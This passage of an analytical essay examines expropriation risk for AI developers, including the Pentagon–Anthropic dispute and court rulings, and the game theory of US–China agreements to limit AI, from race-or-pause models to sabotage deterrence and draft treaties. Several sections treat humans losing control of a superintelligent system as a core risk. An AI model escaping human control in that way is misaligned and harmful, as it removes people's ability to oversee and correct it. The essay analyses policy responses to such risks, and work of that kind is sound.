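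Investors need the investments that succeed to cover their losses on those that fail. Suppose an investment of 100 has a 15% chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worthless. On average it is worth 150. If the state takes 600 from every success, the owners of those assets still make a profit, but the average falls to 60, which is less than the 100 invested, so nobody invests.

A tax announced in advance does less damage. If the state says from the start that it will take 300 from a winner, the bet is worth 105 on average, so the investor still goes ahead. The state would then gain only another 300 by breaking its promise, although that is still far more than 80.

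In Thomas and Worrall's model, a host state would certainly expropriate the company if their relationship lasted only one period, or in the last period of a longer one. If the relationship has no fixed end, the two sides can reach a self-enforcing agreement. The company starts with less investment than would be efficient, increases it over time, and delays much of what it pays the host, so the host always has something to lose by seizing the business. The host is most tempted to do so when output is high, so the company has to offer the host more in later periods.

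Frontier AI developers have some protection against seizure that mines lack, because models soon go out of date, researchers can leave, and developers need new capital every year. A state that seized a developer might end up with data centres and a model that rivals quickly overtook. But if officials came to believe that the next model would be decisive, they would care little about future investment and would behave like the host in Thomas and Worrall's final period.

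Bostrom thinks AI companies may become more exposed to expropriation than defence contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. AI companies employ few people relative to their value, may be blamed for mass unemployment, and could make enormous profits. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, has been telling other technology executives that "we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026).

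### What the US government can do to a developer

The US government can gain a great deal of control over a company without owning it.

| Lever | What it allows | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense Production Act** | Making companies disclose capabilities and give government orders priority | The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic |
| **Foreign-investment review** | Blocking foreign stakes, or limiting their size and votes | President Trump let Nippon Steel buy US Steel, which President Biden had blocked, in return for a "golden share" with veto powers |
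| **Export controls** | Stopping or licensing sales abroad | Repeated changes to the rules for AI chips |
| **Procurement** | Choosing suppliers, setting their terms and excluding some of them | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic |
| **Subsidies** | Attaching conditions to public money | The government took a stake in Intel |

The chip rules changed especially fast. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited AI chip exports to most countries. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but the Trump administration announced on May 13 that it was withdrawing the rule.

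In April, the new administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier export limits. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July the government told the company it would grant the licences after all, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25%.

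The H20 case resembles Vernon's mine. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with one set of rules, and the government changed those rules, then charged Nvidia for reversing the change. Export controls have a legitimate security purpose, so tightening them does not always break a promise. But the April rule is hard to explain as a security measure if 15% of the revenue was enough to lift it.

### The government as shareholder

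In August 2025, the US government took almost 10% of Intel. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) puts the public funding behind the stake at $11.1 billion. Intel had already received $2.2 billion of this, and the government had awarded the other $8.9 billion but not yet paid it. Intel had planned its factories around receiving the money as grants, and the government then asked for equity in return. Intel agreed to the deal, but two weeks earlier Trump had publicly demanded its chief executive's resignation. This is a mild case of a government changing its terms, because the stake came without board seats.

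The federal government has acquired stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the practice. It could extend the practice to AI developers in two different ways. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, which would give the government voting shares and seats on their boards. When asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might". CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%, while Anthropic reportedly had not held such talks.

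The newsletter post *Wind of change* argues that the Sanders plan would be expropriation whatever its rationale, and that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution would require the government to pay market value for the shares. That protection may be weaker than it seems, because Sanders calls the measure a tax, and US courts have rarely treated taxes as takings that require compensation. A government can also claim more of an asset's value without seizing it, as Britain did with North Sea oil.

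A company might voluntarily offer the government a small stake to prevent a larger demand. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* describes a stake of 1%, 2% or 5% as "political insurance", since it would show citizens that founders and investors weren't keeping all the gains. It's doubtful how much this would protect the company, because a government that owns 5% loses nothing financially by seizing the rest. The protection would have to come from voters who received a dividend and wanted the company to stay profitable.

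The same dividend could weaken safety regulation. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that CoinGape says OpenAI was seeking, a 5% government stake would be worth $70 billion. If the government enforced its rules by halting a dangerous training run, and the share price fell by a third, the public's stake would lose about $23 billion in value.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the government objected to conditions it had previously accepted. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the terms for military use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret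 facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. The newsletter writer jhallard points out in *Can You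 Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it's unclear how the Act could have applied to such a dispute.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

A government doesn't necessarily break a promise when it stops buying a product, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. But Hegseth's announcement used the military's relationships with thousands of other companies to threaten Anthropic's private business. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the company submitted evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, compared with a Pentagon agreement worth at most $200 million.

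Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute she considered concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. On March 4, one day after the date on the formal designation, a Pentagon under secretary had written to Amodei in an email about a new draft contract, "we are very close here".

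The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the parallel designation two to one on September 25. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't dispute Lin's reading of the statute in her case, but held that the statute before the D.C. Circuit required no malicious intent. The decisive question for the majority was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during an operation.

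In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two courts also viewed similar evidence differently. The appeals court gave weight to Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had considered what was apparently the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

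For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider boycott. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

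The Pentagon had a real concern, because an army can't plan an operation around a supplier's permission. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions. The Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying from another company. Its decision to punish Anthropic as well matters for AI governance because other developers could see it. The government can accept a safety restriction one year and exclude a company for it the next, so a company that hopes for federal contracts may find it safer never to impose one.

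The damage to investors' confidence seems to have been limited. They bought Anthropic's shares in November while the Pentagon's exclusion was in force.

### Rules that don't arrive

Governments can also fail to carry out rules they told companies to expect. Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July.

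The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. That was a sensible reason, but companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to. The delay didn't cover developers of general-purpose models. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission's powers to inspect those models and fine their developers had taken effect on schedule.

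In the United States, firms can't be sure that state AI laws will survive federal attempts to override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The executive order couldn't repeal any state law, so a developer covered by California's SB-53 still had to comply, but had reason to doubt that the law would last.

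Elections also make government promises harder to rely on. Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and share safety test results. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and any company that had built a reporting system to comply with it was left with a system the order no longer required.

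Companies that expect a government to drop a rule have a reason not to prepare for it. Suppose preparing early costs 10 and preparing in a rush costs 14, but a company that waits spends nothing if the rule is dropped. Waiting is then cheaper on average if the chance of the rule being dropped is above about 29%. These expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If most companies wait, the industry will be unprepared as the deadline approaches, which gives the regulator a stronger case for postponing the rule.

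Expecting stricter rules can be worse for safety than expecting none, because a developer that foresees a limit on the pace of AI development next year may start its largest training run this year.

### How companies protect themselves

Companies that fear a government will change the terms often hold back part of their investment. Thomas and Worrall recount that Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project at Cold Lake in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new national energy programme. The company later resumed the project in six stages, and an executive said, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there." Chemical companies also staged their investments, even where this made little engineering sense, so that they would have something new to offer when a government pressed them.

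An AI developer could build a data centre in stages in the same way, but it might fall behind its competitors while it waited to see how the government behaved. It is more likely to ask for better terms at the start. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) models governments that offer foreign companies cheap mineral rights to make up for a high risk of expropriation. Tax breaks and cheap power for data centres could serve the same purpose. But a generous deal could look scandalous once the company is rich, giving a later government a popular reason to break it.

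Companies can also spread their assets across countries or make their technology hard to run without them. Both tactics make seizure less attractive, but they can make legitimate oversight harder. A government can inspect a model more easily if it is kept in one place and has documentation that outsiders can follow.

### Making promises costly to break

In the earlier example, the state could gain 600 by breaking its promise and would lose 80 in future investment. It would prefer to keep the promise only if breaking it cost at least another 520, or if courts were at least 87% likely to undo the seizure. If the state were already due 300 under a tax agreed in advance, it would have only 300 more to gain, and a 73% chance of reversal would be enough.

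An executive order does very little to make a promise harder to break, because the next president can revoke it with a signature. A statute is harder to undo, since repeal normally needs both houses of Congress and the president. But a statute protects a company only if it limits what officials can do, and the Defense Production Act and both supply-chain laws in the Anthropic dispute give officials discretion. Legislatures also change their minds. The EU proposed, negotiated and adopted its postponement in only eight months.

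An independent agency can keep policy steady across elections if its members serve fixed terms and a president can't dismiss them over a disagreement. That protection depends on presidents respecting it or courts enforcing it. In March 2025, Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. An agency that set the pace of AI development would face stronger political pressure than one that reviews mergers.

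Investment treaties let foreign investors bring claims against a host state before international arbitrators. Sykes argues in *Economic Structure of International Investment Agreements* that these treaties reduce the time-inconsistency problem and so make foreign capital cheaper for the host. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* goes further, contending that governments can no longer easily renegotiate contracts when investors make large profits, so they have to get the first contract right and provide for future events in it. This would be difficult for AI because nobody can list those events in advance.

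Thomas and Worrall were more doubtful about enforcement in 1990, pointing out that international arbitration can't ultimately make a host country pay more compensation than it is willing to. Treaties also don't help American shareholders of an American company in a dispute with the US government.

Sanctions by other governments can backfire if they leave the host government with nothing more to lose. In 1963 the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka, which had nationalized the petrol distribution facilities of American oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalized almost all the other petroleum marketing facilities, since it had already lost the aid. Investors who threaten to withdraw would lose their leverage in the same way if they withdrew everything at the first breach. If penalties grew with each further breach, the government would still have some reason to avoid the next one.

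Domestic courts gave Anthropic partial protection. Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, but her final ruling took six months. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and noting that the country was in an active military conflict. Judges often defer to the government on national security, which a government that seized an AI developer would probably cite. Its case would be most persuasive when the technology was most powerful, so courts might be furthest from the 87% in the example when the state had most to gain. Bostrom suggests other ways to make seizure harder, such as holding assets abroad.

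Stronger protection for investors could also prevent a government from acting on a real danger. The government can avoid some of this conflict by making separate promises about money and control. For example, it could promise to take no more than an agreed share of the profits while keeping the power to stop a training run. Investors would probably ask for compensation whenever the government used that power, but paying a developer for every halt would reward it for starting dangerous runs. The government could instead pay for any assets it takes over, but pay nothing for a halt when the developer has failed a safety test published in advance. Officials might still disguise a seizure as a safety measure, so the people who run the test shouldn't answer to the department that wants the model.

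## When would rival states join an agreement to limit AI?

No court can make the United States or China sign an AI treaty or keep one, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of self-interest. Economists have studied such agreements most closely in environmental policy, where a country can benefit from other countries' restraint without joining in.

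### Ten states and a shared problem

In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett modelled environmental treaties as coalitions that states are free to join or leave. A simple version has ten identical states. Each can pay 1 to cut its pollution, which gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. A state that acts alone loses 0.6, so none does. If all ten act, each receives 4 and pays 1, a net gain of 3.

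Now suppose some of the states form a coalition whose members act only if they gain by acting together. Two members would each receive 0.8 at a cost of 1, so they do nothing. Three would each receive 1.2, a net gain of 0.2, so they act. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop and the leaver would get nothing. The seven outsiders each gain 1.2 without acting.

A fourth member wouldn't stay. It would gain 0.6 as a member but 1.2 if it left, because the other three would carry on without it. In any larger coalition, a member that leaves also saves 1 and gives up only 0.4. A coalition of three is therefore the smallest that acts and the largest that no member wants to leave. With three members, the ten states gain a total of 9, out of a possible 30.

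Barrett found that treaties like this attract many members mainly when cooperation would bring little gain. If the benefit each state's action brings to every state falls from 0.4 to 0.15, a coalition needs seven members before acting is worthwhile, and seven is also the largest stable size. But cooperation by all ten states would then be worth only 0.5 to each, instead of 3.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

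Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, which the basic model wouldn't predict. Two features of the treaty help explain why they did. Members restricted trade in the chemicals, and in some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. In 1990, rich members also agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer ones the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

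In the ten-state example, a state that leaves a full coalition gains 3.6 instead of 3, so it would stay if leaving also cost it more than 0.6 in trade. But a small coalition can't impose a penalty that large. Suppose an outsider loses 0.1 in trade for each member. With three members it loses 0.3 and still prefers to stay out. Once there are more than six members, every remaining state will want to join. The Montreal Protocol reduced this problem by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

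Payments can work at a smaller scale. Three members could attract a fourth by paying it slightly more than 0.6, since its action is worth 1.2 to the three together. Each of the three would still have to resist leaving and letting the others pay.

The negotiators also had an easier problem than AI negotiators would. US officials estimated that preventing skin cancers was worth many times the cost of replacing the chemicals, so the United States had reason to act whatever other countries did.

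### Two leading states and a strategic prize

An AI agreement has fewer essential members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Neither the United States nor China can free-ride as Barrett's outsiders do, because if either refused to join, there would be no agreement and the two would race.

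Cooperation is harder on AI than it was on ozone-destroying chemicals because a state could gain more by breaking the agreement. A country that kept using the chemicals saved some money but gained no power over its neighbours, whereas a state that continued to develop AI while its rival stopped might gain a lasting military advantage. The rival might then be too weak to punish it.

But the winner of an AI race could lose control of what it had built, and the damage would reach both countries. A government that fears this has a selfish reason to slow down both its rival and itself. Whether that reason outweighs the appeal of winning depends on how large the government believes the risk and the gains to be.

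### When a moratorium serves each state's interest

Roussel and colleagues try to calculate when the risk of racing is worth taking. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Pausing means putting safety first, and one of the two states still eventually wins. A state that races against a pausing rival is more likely to win, but any winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. That figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

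A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. Loss of control is worth −*C* to each state. If *C* is 5, the gap between a safe defeat and loss of control is five times the gap between a safe win and a safe defeat.

The payoffs below follow from their formula for two equally capable states that are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires. Under these assumptions, a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82% chance of winning.

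| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.38 |
| **State races, rival pauses** | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.78 |
| **State pauses, rival races** | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.29 |

When *C* is below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Above about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races.

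The second figure is so high because pausing alone lowers the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but cuts the risk of disaster only from 15% to about 12%, since the rival will probably win anyway.

When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a state will pause only if it has some confidence that its rival will too. It must put the chance of that at 79% or more if *C* is 2, but only at 20% or more if *C* is 5. A government that fears disaster only slightly more than defeat would therefore demand much better assurance than one that fears disaster far more.

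A smaller prize also favours restraint. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, perhaps because the technology spreads, the two crossover points fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires has a larger effect on the upper point, which falls to 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

Unequal capability makes a joint pause harder to reach. Suppose one state's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. That state will pause if its rival does, however small *C* is, because a pause protects its lead. The trailing state will keep racing against a pausing leader until *C* reaches 3.6. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though it expects the other state to race, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

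Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the safety summits that began in 2023 and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that either government's estimate has passed 1.6. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The thresholds depend on a model in which each state chooses once and both agree on how bad a disaster would be.

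### Is defeat as bad as disaster?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason given for the United States to race to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. People who favor a race usually argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. According to Katzke and Futerman, it could do so only if it arrived suddenly and made nuclear retaliation unreliable. Those conditions would also make a race very dangerous, because a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished, and researchers would have little time to learn to control the system.

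But they also describe beliefs under which a cautious government would still race. Suppose US officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a system they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider Chinese supremacy as bad as loss of control, building the system carries half the risk of holding back. An agreement would reverse the decision if it convinced them that the chance of China building the system was below 10%. If they also wanted US supremacy for its own sake, that chance would have to be lower still.

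In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government that regards defeat and disaster as equally bad has a *C* of 0. It would race an equally capable rival whatever the rival did, because one state eventually loses even if both pause. Katzke and Futerman assume that if both states hold back, nobody builds superintelligence, so both avoid defeat as well as disaster. In their stag hunt, the same government would hold back if it trusted its rival. A government that fears its rival this much could therefore still join an agreement, but it could accept a halt, or a deal that ends in a tie, more easily than a pause that ends with a winner.

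The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic. It argues that two rival states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because both share the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, and because they consider certain defeat worse than that risk. This reasoning assumes that the rival will race. It explains why two states might be unable to stop once they have started, but if each could make its restraint depend on the other's, choosing not to race would no longer mean certain defeat.

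A government could also doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that artificial general intelligence won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country that comes second can still deter an attack, so states have less to gain from racing and can more easily tolerate a temporary disadvantage under a treaty. Fearon still worries that the technology will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people, which would give the nuclear powers a shared interest in a different kind of limit.

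### Access and sanctions

Rewards and penalties can persuade governments to join when the danger of AI alone doesn't. They should work best on countries with little chance of winning the AI race, because those countries give up less by joining.

The United States has already tried using chips in this way. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that the export rule of January 2025 would have required emerging AI hubs to align with US standards to get advanced chips, for instance by having data centre operators submit plans to limit Chinese equipment. The rule was meant to preserve the American lead, not to limit AI everywhere, but a safety agreement could use the same leverage. The new administration withdrew the rule four months later, which gives other countries reason to be wary of reorganizing their industries around such an offer.

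Chips are a riskier reward for the United States to offer China, because it couldn't take them back if the agreement failed. They would strengthen China's position outside the agreement as well as its reasons to join. Access to AI models over the internet avoids this problem because the supplier can cut it off, but that may also make buyers reluctant to depend on it. A country that ran its hospitals and factories on American models would give Washington a new way to put pressure on it.

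In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose keeping export controls and access to US models out of the talks. This would protect the American lead and leave negotiators less to argue about, but it would also remove the most obvious concession the United States could offer.

Sanctions are the opposite approach. When *C* is 1 in Roussel and colleagues' model, a state gains about 0.07 by breaking a mutual pause, so a slightly larger penalty would keep it in the pause. If the rival is already racing, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.22. These figures are fractions of the value of a safe win. If a safe win means world supremacy, even 7% of that value could exceed the damage from any trade embargo. China and the United States would also hurt themselves by cutting off trade with each other. Sanctions would have to take effect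 before the race is over, because a state with a decisive advantage could ignore them.

### The threat of sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes it, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, so they will stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy facilities. Knowing this, each power has less reason to try to develop superintelligence alone. To make the situation more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states say clearly what would provoke each level of response, build data centres far from cities and let each other see what happens inside them.

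The threat of sabotage makes it less attractive to stay out of an agreement. In Roussel and colleagues' model with a *C* of 1, if a sabotaged project is worth 0 to its owner, the same as a safe defeat, a 13% chance of successful sabotage is enough to stop a state from racing against a rival that has paused. That requirement would be modest if sabotage carried no risk for the attacker, but the attacker has to risk war with a nuclear power, and a target that doubts the attacker's willingness to do so won't be deterred.

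In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Katzke and Futerman treat the same threat as one of the main dangers of a race. They warn that an adversary might wrongly think it could keep a strike limited, and that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Yet they also rely on deterrence. They suggest that once leaders understood the danger, the prospect of such a conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty.

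Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, because radar can detect a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong critique of a later plan, notes that AI has no equivalent, so governments would have to rely on experts known for disagreeing with each other. A state might strike over a harmless training run or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

Threatened states may also protect themselves instead of limiting their AI development. A government that expected sabotage could spread its computing power across many sites or build underground, which would make its work harder to attack and harder for others to inspect.

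### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe what a strict agreement might contain. They think superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction, and want to postpone it until it is safe, potentially for decades.

Their draft puts the United States and China in charge of an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. It bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. By their estimate, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the limit is below what was used to train some models already released. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored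 facility. The draft also restricts research that would make superintelligence easier to build.

The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports, and the coalition would disrupt any attempt to build superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol also used trade penalties to press countries to join, but it didn't authorize members to disrupt production in countries that refused.

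The two leading states get no such reward, but each gets a halt to the other's project and can keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that AI companies and financial markets would suffer, and that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist. The draft therefore appeals only to governments that already take the danger very seriously. Scher and colleagues think governments should, because even a 10% chance of extinction far exceeds the risks they accept elsewhere, for instance from nuclear power.

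### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a more permissive design, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. The team gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

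Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement in which the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips and move almost all existing ones to data centres that both can audit. Companies keep training and selling AI, but only up to a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, at roughly the level of the best human experts, and spend about a decade using AI of that level to work on safety.

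| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | China stops its most dangerous work, but the US gives up its lead | Time for safety work and continued growth, but China catches up |
| **China** | An equal role on the council and a halt to the US project | An enforced tie, with access to published research |
| **Other states** | Security and AI infrastructure, or sanctions if they refuse | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but little say |

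Plan A offers the two powers more than the draft treaty does, because they can keep gaining from AI as long as neither gets ahead. It is also meant to make a return to racing less tempting. Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, the data centres built under it should be destroyed so that nobody could race with the extra computing power.

That provision may discourage governments from joining. According to the LessWrong critique, each country could cripple the other's economy along with its own, and might do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China depended less on AI chips, for example, mutual destruction could leave it relatively stronger. The plan also has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, Chinese regulators consider a new training method safe and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents threaten each other until they compromise. One of the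 plan's authors concedes in a reply that someone may find a better procedure, but maintains that even this loose arrangement improves on the present situation.

The scenario assumes that China agrees partly because it is losing. The LessWrong critic doubts that Chinese leaders will think they are losing. The critic estimates the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and China is ahead in electricity production, batteries and industrial robots. In reply, the AI Futures Project author concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to.

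### Terms that attract one side and repel the other

American sceptics agree with Plan A about China's interests but draw the opposite conclusion. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware and would gain by slowing everyone else down. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would be attracted by access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

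Under Roussel and colleagues' formula, a government with a comfortable lead has to be fairly frightened before it will trade that lead for a tie. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, a pause that preserves its lead is worth 0.88 to the leader and 0.12 to the other state. A guaranteed tie worth 0.5 to each would satisfy the state that is behind, however small *C* is. But the leader would prefer a tie to a race only if *C* were above 1.7, and it would still gain by cheating on a trusting rival unless *C* were above 2.2.

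The United States may also expect its lead to grow. Anthropic argues that if the US and its allies stop chip smuggling and the copying of American models, they may lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company says that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. The lead would also make staying out of an agreement more attractive to US officials, at least until they began to worry about what American companies were building.

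The AI Futures Project later suggested that the United States could adopt its own limits on AI first, offer to keep them if China adopted similar ones, and relax them if China sped up. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, so a US slowdown would leave them less to copy. If that is right, the leading country gives up less by pausing than a simple game-theory model implies. The project's estimates of how much time a US slowdown would gain come from its own forecasting model, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

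Neither the United States nor China is likely to take the other's word that it is complying. In the alternative scenarios that Kokotajlo describes to 80,000 Hours, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance. Verifying US compliance is especially important because the United States leads in AI, so a secret US project would probably be the most dangerous one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

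The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. The talks achieved little. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both countries send senior officials and technical experts to exchange methods for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They don't want the dialogue to become an arms control negotiation.

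President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. In July, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* for "AI safety in parallel", which he described as modest but vital. Measures that each country takes for its own benefit don't require much trust, but they won't include sacrifices that a country would make only under a treaty.

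After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. These are the most concrete results so far, but they commit the governments to talk, not to limit what their companies build.

The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

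In November 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded in their written accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of principle also came without inspections or penalties, but neither government could easily deny having made it. If Bessent's description is accurate, both governments would have given up very little by including a sentence in their accounts.

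Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of discussions since October 2019 and published three reports on terminology. Shared definitions would be useful in a treaty that had to specify which training runs it prohibited.

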